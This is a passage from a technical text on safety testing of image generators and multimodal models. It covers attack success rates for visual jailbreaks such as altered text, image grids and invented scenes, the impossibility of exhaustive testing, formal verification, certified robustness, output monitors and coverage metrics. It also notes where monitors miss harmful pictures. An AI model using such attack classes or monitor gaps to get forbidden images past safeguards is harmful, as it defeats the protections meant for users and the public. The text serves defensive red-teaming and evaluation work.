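Intent is the least reliable way to classify an input, because the system cannot observe it. A medical student and someone who enjoys gore may type the same prompt. Testers can record their own intent, but they should not assume that only attackers will send a prompt they wrote as an attack.

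### Does robustness to one class predict robustness to another?

If results for one class of input predicted results for the others, a team could test a few classes thoroughly and draw conclusions about the rest. The most direct evidence on this comes from Chen and colleagues, who put the same 313 requests into five kinds of attack image. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

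| Attack picture | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-3-4B | GLM-4.1V-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 0 | 1 | 13 | 29 | 73 |
| Altered text, version A | 81 | 2 | 90 | 96 | 78 |
| Altered text, version B | 83 | 0 | 41 | 95 | 39 |
| Several pictures in a grid | 28 | 32 | 29 | 60 | 84 |
| Invented scene | 26 | 3 | 24 | 57 | 67 |

A tester who tried only plain text in pictures would have concluded that GPT-4o was safe against written requests in images, but altered text succeeded on more than 80 percent of the same requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted four of the attacks almost completely, but the grid succeeded against it about a third of the time. Layout also affected the results, as two versions of the grid with different padding and borders succeeded 60 and 41 percent of the time on Gemma-3-4B.

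The table also contains some evidence that robustness carries over. Gemma-3-4B was fairly weak against everything, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was strong against most things. The five models' ranking on plain text is nearly the same as their ranking on the grid, but it is almost no help in predicting their ranking on altered text. Five models are too few to establish a general pattern, but the results suggest that robustness extends to some neighbouring classes and not to others.

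Lee and colleagues' results are similarly mixed. They also tested tasks with written answers, using a separate set of harmful targets. The table shows the percentage of harmful outputs for four of their 15 models.

| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 | OmniGen2 | UniWorld-V1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed prompt, picture out | 26.4 | 44.0 | 55.8 | 59.6 |
| Edit of one picture | 29.0 | 51.6 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
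| Composition of several pictures | 34.8 | 43.5 | 26.1 | 28.5 |
| Series of edits | 31.3 | 53.9 | 17.4 | 36.0 |
| Typed prompt, text out | 6.2 | 36.4 | 44.3 | 49.8 |
| Picture in, text out | 5.5 | 26.5 | 32.8 | 47.2 |
| Picture and text in, text out | 12.7 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 43.3 |

GPT-5 did better than Gemini 2.5 on all seven tasks, so a buyer who compared them on any one task would have picked the same winner. But a model's failure rate on one task did not predict its rate on another. GPT-5 failed on 6.2 percent of typed questions and a third of the compositions. The two open models failed most often on typed prompts for pictures and least often on compositions or series of edits, where GPT-5 was comparatively weak.

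*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) compared visual and written versions of the same requests on six frontier models. One kind of attack worked much better on Claude Haiku 4.5 as a picture than as text. Another kind, based on analogies, worked better as text, succeeding 24.5 percent of the time on GPT-5.2, compared with 13.2 percent as a picture. Neither pictures nor text were consistently safer, even for a single model.

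Research on defences has found similar results. *CoDefend* (2025) reports that a method for cleaning altered pixels from pictures also stopped previously unseen pixel attacks, which is good evidence of transfer within one class. But *MMT-ARD* (2025) describes older defences that were trained on single-channel attacks and fail when an attack combines text and pictures.

Robustness probably carries over from one class of input to another when the same safeguard handles both. Lee and colleagues found that when GPT-5 refused text tasks, the model itself usually declined in words. On picture tasks, every refusal came from the surrounding system, which blocked the request. Training the model to decline in conversation may have had little effect on what it would draw.

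Testers could check this explanation for a particular product if they had a log of which safeguard stopped each request. If the same monitor stops both plain requests and series of edits, its success on one is some reason to expect success on the other. That reason is weaker when the pictures differ in kind, because a monitor that recognises gore may still allow a forged record. A team with little time will probably learn more from a few tests in each class than from hundreds of variations within one class.

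## Why exhaustive testing of inputs is infeasible

A team that tries a few inputs from every class still leaves almost all inputs untried, even with a bigger budget. This argument assumes that there are far too many possible inputs to try, that every test has a finite budget, and that a result for one input does not show what will happen with another unless something connects the two. If so, a test without failures cannot by itself establish that a system never fails.

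### Counting the inputs

A digital colour picture usually stores three 8-bit numbers for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels therefore contains 25,165,824 bits. The number of possible pictures is 2 to the power 25,165,824, which has about 7.6 million digits.

There are fewer possible text prompts than images, but still far too many to test. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 to the power 250 possible prompts of 50 tokens. A computer testing a billion prompts a second since the beginning of the universe would have tested fewer than 10 to the power 27 of them.

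Nearly all of these pictures look like static and nearly all of the prompts are gibberish, but excluding them would still leave too many inputs to test. If only ten of the 100,000 tokens made sense at each position, 10 to the power 50 prompts would remain. Testers who excluded all the gibberish would also miss some attacks that use encoded text, which looks like nonsense to a person.

A much more generous count ignores the exact wording and treats two requests as the same if they share a few broad features.

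| Feature | Options | Combinations so far |
|---|---|---|
| Harm category | 20 | 20 |
| Subject of the picture | 50 | 1,000 |
| Style | 30 | 30,000 |
| Language | 20 | 600,000 |
| Channel | 5 | 3,000,000 |
| Length of the conversation | 10 | 30,000,000 |

This grid has 30 million cells, and each cell is still broad. One might contain every Hindi request, made in the third turn of a conversation, for a violent watercolour of a head of state based on an uploaded photograph.

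The six testers of the imaginary image editor made 540 edits a day between them, so trying each of the 30 million cells once would take them more than 200 years. A large developer with automated tools could work far faster, since 30 million pictures is only 1 percent of what people make with OpenAI's image tools in a week. But a team learns little about a cell from one picture. It needs about 150 attempts per cell to have a 95 percent chance of catching a failure that occurs on one random seed in fifty. Testing a single prompt per cell would therefore take 4.5 billion pictures, and a person or a program would have to judge every one.

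Testers cannot try every seed, even with only one prompt per cell. If the seed is a 32-bit number, it has about 4.3 billion possible values, so the grid would need about 130 quadrillion pictures. Generating them at 3 billion a week would take more than 800,000 years. Testers can shrink the grid by covering only combinations of two or three features, but they may then miss failures that depend on larger combinations.

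### What one test settles

Testers can cover a large number of possible inputs without trying each one if they can infer the untested results from the tested ones. When a bridge has safely carried a 40-tonne lorry, engineers don't need to test it with the same lorry carrying less, because they know from mechanics that a lighter load puts less strain on the bridge. No comparable law lets testers infer from a system's refusal of one prompt that it will also refuse a reworded version.

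Suppose a team tries a million prompts and sees no forbidden picture. Two generators could respond identically to all million and differ on the next one, so the team can't tell from the results which one it has. To predict the response to the next prompt, the team needs a linking assumption that findings from tested inputs also hold for untested ones. Such an assumption can be reasonable and still be false. In Chen and colleagues' tests, for example, GPT-4o's resistance to plain text in pictures did not extend to altered text.

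The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the classic version of this argument about ordinary programs and circuits in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970). He described a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers and could receive 2 to the power 54 pairs, about 18 quadrillion. A multiplication took only tens of microseconds, but trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its working life, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so it had to get all of them right. He concluded that programmers can use testing to "show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

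People often repeat Dijkstra's remark without its condition, which is that the tester treats the mechanism as a black box. In *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (July 1970), he added that random sampling also fails, because it can miss whole classes of critical cases. His remedy was to study the program's structure until one can prove the linking assumption that if certain cases work, "all others must work as well".

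Engineers can rule out some input variations by reading an image product's code instead of testing each one. For example, if a keyword filter converts every letter to lower case before it looks for forbidden words, capital letters make no difference to the filter. But the generator behind the filter may still respond differently to capitals.

Taken literally, the remark is also too strong. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that testers can try every input if the set is small enough, and that tests do rule out bugs for the inputs tried. For an image generator, though, each test covers only one prompt with one seed on one version of the generator.

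Dijkstra also required his multiplier to get every product right, a stricter standard than many people apply to image generators. A developer might tolerate one mildly violent picture in a million. Random samples can support a claim about how often a system fails, which needs less evidence than a claim that it never fails.

### Grouping similar inputs

Software testers have long divided large input spaces into equivalence classes, groups of inputs that a program should treat alike. Suppose a website sells fireworks only to people aged 18 or over. A tester might enter 17, 18 and 40 and skip 41, because the code only checks whether the age is at least 18. A team testing an image generator could hope to group portraits, or requests for images of blood, in the same way.

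Testers can group 40 and 41 together in the age check because the code shows that both will give the same result. A neural network has no line of code that handles all portraits in one way, so testers have to group inputs by how similar they look to people.

Adversarial examples include photographs that a model misreads after pixel changes too small to notice. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with guaranteed stability, that each layer of a network can enlarge the differences it receives, and that these enlargements multiply. Twenty layers that each doubled a difference would make it about a million times larger.

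Even the pictures that look exactly like one photograph are too numerous to test in full. If every colour value in a 1,024 by 1,024 picture can stay the same or move one level up or down, there are 3 to the power 3,145,728 variants, a number with about 1.5 million digits.

Prompts with similar wording can also require different responses. Changing "adult" to "child" in a prompt alters one word and may turn a lawful request into a criminal one, so testers can't group prompts simply by counting changed words.

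Grouping similar inputs is still useful. Brau and colleagues note that adversarial changes are easy to compute but rarely arise by chance unless they are large. A team concerned only with ordinary users can therefore put more trust in a group of similar photographs than a team concerned with skilled attackers can. Groups also help a team spread out its tests, but they don't establish that the untested members are safe.

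### Proving a property for a whole region

A proof can establish a claim for infinitely many cases without checking each one. For example, we can prove that the square of a real number is never negative. Formal verification applies this idea to programs. For a neural network, a verifier takes a set of permitted inputs and a condition on the output. It tries either to prove that every input in the set produces an output that meets the condition or to find an input that does not, but it sometimes runs out of time.

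*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified an experimental system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The system consisted of 45 small networks, each with five inputs such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. Earlier certification methods had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. But distances and speeds vary continuously, so a dangerous error could lie between the tested values.

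These networks consist of weighted sums and ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. To check a property, the researchers wrote the network as a set of equations and added a description of a violation, for example that the other aircraft is directly ahead and the network reports no conflict. They then searched for values that satisfied both the equations and the description. Any solution would be a counterexample. If no solution exists, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

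The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Once a solver knows whether each one receives a positive or a negative number, the remaining equations are easy to solve. Each network had 300 ReLUs, so there are 2 to the power 300 combinations, or about 10 to the power 90. The Reluplex algorithm considers a ReLU's two cases separately only when it has to, and often it had to do this for only about a tenth of them. It proved one property of this kind for 42 networks in about three and a half hours of computing time. Another property took more than four days for 41 networks, and the algorithm timed out on four more.

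Katz and colleagues also showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. No known method solves every problem of this type in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. For example, one set of problems in an annual contest for verifiers turns logic puzzles into small networks that can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve all of these puzzles quickly.

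The worst case may not be typical, and verifiers have improved greatly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The largest network had 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 in each of the aircraft networks.

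The growth in size somewhat overstates the field's progress. Most of the image problems concern small changes to a single picture. The contest's vision transformers, for instance, have only two or three layers, and the verifier checks changes of at most one colour level in pictures 32 pixels wide. Verifiers also contain bugs. The fourth-place tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, though the winner gave only one.

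Ladner and colleagues also describe problems involving image generators that draw the view from a car, with another vehicle at a requested distance, in images 32 or 64 pixels wide. Each generator has five inputs, the distance and four random numbers, and each problem restricts all five to small ranges. A commercial generator accepts free text, starts from a grid of random numbers and may run its network tens of times for one picture. No result in the contest comes close to proving a property of such a system for every prompt.

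### Certificates for single pictures

Another approach is to build a classifier whose individual answers come with a guarantee. Randomized smoothing does this by adding random noise to a picture many times, classifying each noisy copy and choosing the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer stays the same for every change to the picture smaller than

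R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is the probability of the most common answer, and p₂ is the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values, where each value runs from 0 (none of that colour) to 1 (the maximum).

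If σ is 0.5, p₁ is 97.7 percent and p₂ is 2.3 percent, the two positions are about 2 and −2, so R is 0.25 × 4, or 1. The formula works because, after a small change to the picture, the new cloud of noisy copies still mostly overlaps the old one, so the winner's share can fall only gradually. R is the distance at which, in the worst case, the runner-up's share could equal the winner's.

The theorem applies to an original classifier of any size or design, but the guarantee covers only the vote. Nobody can compute p₁ and p₂ exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates them from samples. The guarantee therefore holds with high probability rather than certainty.

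A radius of 1 is also smaller than it sounds. It covers changing one pixel by 255 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. But changing every colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel picture by a single level, which nobody would notice, amounts to a distance of about 1.5, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

Cohen and colleagues tested their method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their classifiers correctly classified 49 percent of the test pictures with a guaranteed radius of 0.5, and 37 percent with a radius of 1.

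Newer designs avoid the sampling by limiting how much a network can enlarge any difference between inputs. If the network cannot enlarge differences at all, the answer is guaranteed not to change within a radius equal to the gap between the two highest scores divided by the square root of 2, which can be calculated after a single run. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) extended this method to a network with 2 billion parameters. On ImageNet it reached 41.2 percent certified accuracy at a radius of about 0.14, and a version trained for larger changes reached 22.4 percent at a radius of 1. The second figure is lower than the one for smoothing in 2019, but these guarantees are not probabilistic.

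Transformers, the design behind most current language models, are harder to limit in this way because their attention mechanism can enlarge differences without bound. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those for older image networks.

### Properties without a formula

All of these methods need a condition that can be stated mathematically, such as "the answer does not change" or "the network does not report that the path is clear". "The picture is not sexual" does not meet this requirement, because no known formula over pixel values separates sexual images from swimwear advertisements, medical diagrams and classical nudes. People also disagree about some of these cases.

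Even a precise condition may be the wrong one to check. One property that Katz and colleagues checked was false for 35 of the aircraft networks, but further analysis found the behaviour acceptable because the networks tended to repeat their previous advice.

A developer could use a second network to supply the missing definition. The image generators in the contest are already paired with a network that estimates the distance to the vehicle in each picture. If that network were replaced with a classifier for sexual images, a successful proof would show that no permitted input produces a picture the classifier flags. But if the classifier missed sexual drawings, the generator could produce them and the proof would still be valid.

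Certificates for the classifier itself wouldn't fix this. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a classifier labels a forbidden picture as safe, the certificate guarantees only that the classifier will also label very similar pictures as safe.

In 1970 Dijkstra answered a similar complaint from programmers, who said that proofs were impractical because nobody knew exactly what a real program should do. He replied that incomplete requirements can still contain exact parts. For an image product, one exact requirement is that the app sends every finished picture to the monitor and withholds it if the score is above the limit. This requirement concerns ordinary code, so engineers may be able to prove that the app meets it without defining a sexual image. A proof would rule out faults in which the app fails to send some pictures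 to its monitor.

### Checking every picture

If an app sends every finished picture to a monitor and blocks any that score above a limit, the developer no longer has to predict which prompts are dangerous. The monitor judges the picture regardless of the prompt, so the developer can enforce the limit for all 10^250 prompts without testing any of them.

Exhaustive testing also cannot establish whether a low score from the monitor means that a picture is acceptable, because the monitor's possible inputs include every picture the generator might produce. The specialised detectors that Zhu and colleagues tried on ordinary-looking harmful pictures missed more than half of them.

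The exchange is often still worthwhile because a monitor has a narrower job than a generator, and the developer can test it on pictures people have already labelled. The monitor can also check every picture the service makes, including those from prompts no tester would have thought of. A single false alarm does little harm, but at a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, a service that makes 3 billion pictures a week would wrongly block 3 million of them.

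A monitor can't identify some harms from the finished picture alone. A photograph of a woman in a bikini may be a holiday snapshot or an edit of a colleague's portrait made without consent, and the two may look the same. To tell them apart, the monitor needs the uploaded portrait and the instruction, so the developer again has to consider all the possible combinations of inputs. Users who download the model's weights can also run it without the monitor.

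Developers can also put a filter in front of the generator. Ladner and colleagues include two small sentence classifiers, with about 4,000 parameters each, whose contributors suggest that verified networks of this sort could screen inputs to larger systems. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The verifier then takes a box of values that contains several rewordings of one sentence and tries to prove that the small network classifies every point in the box the same way. A rewording that nobody thought of may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

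### Claims that survive the argument

Black-box tests alone cannot establish that no input makes an open-ended image system produce a forbidden picture, because they cover a negligible share of the possible inputs. This would still be true with a thousand times as many tests.

Even though testers cannot try every input, a single prohibited image disproves the claim that a system never produces one. A test that finds no failures can also support a claim about how often the system fails on similar inputs, provided the team explains how it chose the test inputs and has some reason to expect similar ones in future.

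A developer can make the input space small enough to test in full. Suppose a greeting-card app offers 200 fixed prompts with five fixed seeds each. It can produce only 1,000 pictures, which two reviewers could check in a day. The company could then store the approved pictures and never run the generator for customers. If it later lets customers type a 20-letter name for the generator to draw on the card, the number of possible names alone is about 2 followed by 28 zeros.

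## Measuring coverage against a list, a grid or a model's internals

Any test of an open-ended image generator tries practically none of its possible inputs. Testers who want to report coverage therefore measure it over something smaller, such as a list of harms. The general formula is

coverage = units that the tests reached / all units in the chosen space

Measuring coverage requires choosing the units and deciding what counts as reaching one. Suppose a team tests nine of ten harm categories, all in English, on a product that supports 20 languages. It has covered 90 percent of the categories and 5 percent of the languages. Both figures are correct, but reporting "90 percent coverage" without naming the units would mislead most readers.

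*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) sets out three properties that a coverage measure should have. Adding tests should never lower it, the order of the tests should not change it, and it should have a known maximum so that testers can tell when to stop. A count of reached units from a fixed list has all three properties, but several more elaborate measures lack at least one.

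### Harm categories

A harm taxonomy sorts forbidden outputs into categories. Taxonomy coverage is the number of categories a team tested divided by the number in the taxonomy. It is easy to compute and explain, and it quickly shows when a team has missed a category on its own list.

Measured coverage depends on how finely the list divides harms. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on testing language models, used one collection of harmful prompts with 44 categories and another with 10. Suppose a team tests one narrow subject from each category on a list of 10. Its coverage of that list is 100 percent. If a longer list splits the same harms into 44 categories and each subject belongs to only one of them, the same tests cover 23 percent.

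Unless the team sets a higher minimum, a category also counts as covered after a single prompt, so one request for a violent cartoon gives the same coverage score as a thousand varied requests for violent pictures.

Measuring coverage against a taxonomy cannot reveal harms that the taxonomy omits. *Vipera* (Huang, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which 25 people with disabilities reviewed generated pictures. They noticed that the pictures mostly showed disabled people in wheelchairs, and as sad, lonely or incapable. Some of these stereotypes were not in existing taxonomies, so a team could have covered every category without looking for them. Asking people to review pictures without a list is one way to find harms to add to the taxonomy.

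### Combinations of factors

Some failures appear only when two conditions occur together. A filter might work in Hindi and on uploaded photographs but fail on Hindi requests that come with a photograph. Combination testing, which software engineers developed for ordinary programs, looks for such failures by making sure that particular values appear together in at least one test. Its coverage formula is

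*t*-way coverage = combinations of *t* values that appear in the tests / all possible combinations of *t* values

For pairs, *t* is 2, and for triples it is 3. Engineers call a set of tests that reaches 100 percent a covering array.

The grid of 30 million cells described earlier had 20 harm categories, 50 subjects, 30 styles, 20 languages, 5 channels and 10 conversation lengths. It contains only 6,950 pairs of values, and each test covers 15 of them. Covering every pair takes at least 1,500 tests, because there are 50 × 30 = 1,500 subject-style pairs and each test covers only one of them. A good design varies the other four factors within those same tests, so that the remaining pairs need few extra tests or none.

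By the same reasoning, covering every triple takes at least 30,000 tests, because the largest groups combine 50 subjects and 30 styles with either 20 languages or 20 harm categories. At their combined rate of 540 edits a day, the six testers of the imaginary image editor could run the 1,500 tests for pairs in about three days and the 30,000 for triples in about 56.

The saving is large, but most combinations remain untested. A set of 1,500 tests covers at most 5 percent of the 30,000 triples of subject, style and language. It may also include a particular pair only once, which is too few times to catch a failure that occurs on only a few random seeds.

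Some combinations are impossible or unlawful. For example, an editor cannot apply a mask when there is no picture. Testers should remove such combinations from the denominator and list them, so that readers can tell an impossible combination from one the team skipped.

The case for stopping at pairs or triples rests on experience with ordinary software. *TestifAI* (2026) explains that the method assumes most failures involve only a few factors. *Effective Technical Reviews* (2024) says it is well known from statistics that testing all pairs of values finds most defects, and testing all triples finds almost all of them. It recommends covering every pair and adding triples where there is a particular concern. This source reports accepted practice, which is weaker evidence than the defect records themselves. The claim is plausible, though, because a programmer's instruction usually depends on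 one or two conditions, such as "if the file is a video and the user is offline".

There is less reason to expect this of a learned system. A neural network combines all its inputs in the same calculation, and nobody wrote separate rules for language and style. A failure may also depend on something the grid leaves out, such as the padding and borders that affected results in Chen and colleagues' tests.

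*Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) applied combination testing to a program that finds objects in photographs, sorting the objects into a few simple classes, such as people and vehicles, and calculating pass rates over combinations of two, three and four. It concluded that such tests would never reproduce the developer's quality figures. A likely reason is that a covering array gives rare combinations much more weight than they have in ordinary use. The trial involved one detector and did not measure how many factors a typical failure needs, so it is better evidence against using these pass rates to estimate failure rates than against using covering arrays to find failures.

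The way testers divide the factors also changes what full coverage means. *M³-Test* (2026) makes this point about models that answer questions about pictures. Suppose testers have five ways to alter the picture and five ways to alter the question, each at four strengths. If they treat the 20 altered pictures as one factor and the 20 altered questions as another, 100 percent pairwise coverage takes 400 tests. If they instead treat the picture alteration, its strength, the question alteration and its strength as four separate factors, they can reach 100 percent with 25 tests.

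*M³-Test* therefore runs every combination as a reference and checks which failures a reduced set of tests would have missed. A team testing an image generator could do this on a small part of its grid before relying on pairwise tests for the rest. Without such a check, pairwise coverage is still a sensible way to spread a limited number of tests, but it is weak evidence that few failures remain.

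### Diversity and spread

Testers can also measure how much their tests differ from one another. The simplest measure is a count of distinct values, such as the number of countries named in the prompts. Shannon entropy also reflects how evenly the prompts use those values:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of all mentions that belong to value *i*. If a set of prompts mentions four countries equally often, H is 2. If one country gets 97 percent of the mentions and the other three get 1 percent each, H is about 0.24.

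Counting words misses similarities in meaning, so many teams use embeddings. An embedding model converts each prompt or picture into a list of numbers that work like coordinates, and items with similar content are usually close together. A team can measure the average distance between its tests, or divide the space into clusters and count the share that contain a test. The average distance lacks the first of the three properties Kim and colleagues require, because adding a test close to the existing ones lowers it.

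Coverage also depends on how testers measure diversity. Kim and colleagues point out that two pictures can look identical to a person and produce very different activity in a neural network. A set containing both could therefore count as diverse by network activity but not by appearance. When Kim and colleagues applied one clustering method to a standard collection of 10,000 test pictures, it sorted them into 40 clusters. Forty pictures, one from each cluster, were enough for full coverage by that measure, although the other 9,960 could still reveal faults.

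Even clusters based on meaning only approximate what happens inside the model. *Less is Enough* (2026), a paper on choosing varied training data, compares clusters with features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers extract from a model. It shows that data can reach a cluster without activating every relevant feature associated with it.

Some automated attackers are designed to search for diverse prompts. They keep an archive with one slot for each combination of, for example, a harm category and an attack style. A new prompt enters the archive only if its slot is empty or it works better than the prompt already there. This stops the attacker from producing many versions of its first success. The share of slots filled also measures coverage.

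An empty slot, though, may mean either that the system resists that kind of attack or that the attacker is bad at it. A filled slot holds only one success, however many the attacker found, so the archive also doesn't show how common failures are.

### Expanding human prompts with AI

Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *From Seed to Harvest*, tried to make a set of text-to-image attacks more diverse without losing the ideas of the people who wrote them. They started with the Adversarial Nibbler collection, which had grown to 6,105 prompts, 3,748 of them unique. The collection had eight times as many prompts for sexual content as for hate, so they took 250 prompts from each of four categories (bias, hate, sexual content and violence), drawing on as many participants as possible.

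They also sorted the participants' accounts of their attacks into seven strategies. Seven strategies and four harms give a grid of 28 combinations, and the original collection had examples of 24. They then used language models to apply every strategy to every seed prompt.

Four language models each wrote five variants for each pair of seed and strategy, giving 20 candidates per pair. The researchers used an embedding model to group the candidates into four clusters and kept one from each. This should have produced 28,000 prompts, but the language models refused some requests, leaving 27,650. Each prompt went to five image generators, DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, which made more than 138,000 images. The process took about 12 hours of computing, compared with months for collecting the human prompts.

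To measure diversity, a program extracted the names of places, nationalities and religious or political groups from the prompts. Three automatic detectors then checked the pictures: NudeNet for exposed body parts, Stable Diffusion's safety filter mainly for sexual content, and Q16 for a broader range of inappropriate material. The last three columns give the percentage of pictures each detector flagged.

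| Prompt set | Different places | Entropy | NudeNet | Stable Diffusion filter | Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 58 | 5.28 | 41.1 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| AI-written from seeds only | 186 | 6.34 | 40.0 | 3.0 | 16.7 |
| AI-written from strategies only | 130 | 5.99 | 51.4 | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| AI-written from seeds and strategies | 535 | 7.48 | 30.8 | 36.3 | 11.7 |

The combined method produced by far the most varied set of names. An entropy of 5.28 is equivalent to using about 39 names equally often, and 7.48 to using about 179.

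Part of this increase follows from the design. One of the seven strategies was an instruction to vary the place in the prompt, so the number of places partly measures how well the language models followed it. The expanded set is also about 28 times as large as the human one, and a larger set usually contains more names. Counting again in a random sample of 1,000 prompts from the expanded set would give a fairer comparison.

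Two detectors flagged a smaller share of pictures from the expanded set than from the human set, and the third flagged more than twice as large a share, though Quaye and colleagues describe the two sets' success rates as comparable. For the human prompts, the detectors judged pictures that participants had chosen to submit as failures, while for the expanded prompts they judged one picture per generator, whatever it showed. This difference would tend to make the human set look more successful.

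The new place names could be most useful for finding stereotypes about particular countries, but the detectors were poorly suited to this. NudeNet flagged 31 percent of the pictures from prompts in the bias category, presumably for nudity. Q16, the only one of the three detectors intended to cover bias, flagged 6 percent. The expanded set may have exposed many regional stereotypes that all the detectors missed.

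The study makes a good case for combining human ideas with automated variation, because the sets written from seeds alone or strategies alone did much worse on the Stable Diffusion filter and named fewer places. But the method depends on its seeds, so the language models may produce 28 variations on every other kind of harm and still miss one that the original participants never thought of. Quaye and colleagues also warn that models trained mostly on English may add stereotypes when they write about unfamiliar places.

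### The history of neuron coverage

All the measures so far concern inputs. Researchers have also tried to measure how much of the model the tests exercise. For ordinary software, programmers often use code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing. Code coverage is of little use for neural networks because almost any input runs the same code.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is a small unit of the network that computes one number. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold *t* for at least one test:

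neuron coverage = |{n : out(n, x) > t for at least one test x}| / |N|

N is the set of all neurons, and out(n, x) is the output of neuron *n* for input *x*. In an example from the paper, a picture of a red car activates five of a small network's eight neurons, so coverage is 5/8, or 62.5 percent. If a second picture activates two of the other three, coverage rises to 7/8. For most of the systems Pei and colleagues tested, one random input ran all the code but activated fewer than 10 percent of the neurons.

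DeepXplore altered test inputs to activate new neurons and, at the same time, to make similar networks disagree. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One network steered correctly on a road photograph but turned towards the guardrail when the photograph was slightly darker.

These errors were real, but finding them did not show that neuron coverage had helped. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the search for adversarial inputs was more likely responsible.

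In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the link between coverage and successful attacks more directly. They added a term rewarding higher coverage to two standard attack methods, then used them to produce 2,095 test sets with more than 200,000 pictures for eight networks. Of 64 results, only two showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural pictures. They stressed that these were correlations and did not call the measure useless, but they warned against making it the goal of testing.

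Another problem is that measured coverage depends on the threshold. In one example, the same input to the same small network yields 67 percent coverage with a threshold of 0 and 17 percent with a threshold of 0.75.

Later work found some uses for neuron coverage but did not resolve the doubts about it. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that tests designed to raise coverage were less effective than attacks that used the network's internal calculations directly, although the coverage tests did reveal some defects that remained after retraining on those attacks. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) made the more basic objection that high neuron coverage means the tests exercised what the network learned in training, so a test set may score well because it shares the training set's gaps.

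In 2023 other researchers introduced NLC, which measures how widely neurons' outputs vary and so needs no threshold. Kim and colleagues showed that this variance can fall as a team runs more tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. NLC therefore ignores any test that lowers the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, shuffling the same pictures changed it by up to 10.4 percent.

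### What has replaced it

Most of that research used fairly small image classifiers. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage measures on five transformer language models. The measures tracked the variety of test inputs fairly well but were almost useless for identifying tests that caused errors, which added only 0.32 percent more coverage than inputs containing mere noise.

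Wei and colleagues developed replacement coverage measures for safety tests of language models. They give the model 100 harmful prompts and record the activity in its middle layers, then use a standard statistical method to find the 64 directions along which this activity varies most. Their simplest measure is the share of these directions that at least one test prompt activates strongly. Other measures count pairs of directions that are active together or calculate the share of clusters that the tests reach.

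A good measure of safety testing should hardly change when harmless prompts are added to a set of harmful ones. The six new measures met this standard better than those based on counting neurons. On one collection, adding harmless prompts raised the average of five neuron-based measures by 21.6 percent and the average of the six new ones by 0.8 percent. Plain neuron coverage was already at 99 to 100 percent before the harmless prompts were added, so it could not have distinguished a good test set from a bad one.

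The new measures also have limits. The simplest one had almost no room to improve on Qwen, one of the three models, because almost every direction was active from the start, compared with about half for the others. It also rose about as much when the researchers added ordinary harmful prompts as when they added successful attacks, though the average of all six measures rose more with the attacks. The 100 initial prompts determine the directions, so if they omit a harm, the measure may have no direction for it, just as an incomplete taxonomy may have no category for it.

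*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, sorts coverage measures for feed-forward networks, which pass data through their layers in one direction, by whether they cover neurons, layers, paths or connections. It treats measures for transformers and some other designs separately. No successor to neuron coverage seems to have become established for diffusion models or for models that take both text and pictures. Diffusion makes it harder to define a unit of coverage because the generator runs the same network tens of times for one picture. A neuron may be active at the first step and inactive at the last, so testers would have to decide whether to count it once or separately for each step. Activating every neuron in the generator would also not exercise the product's other networks, such as the monitor.

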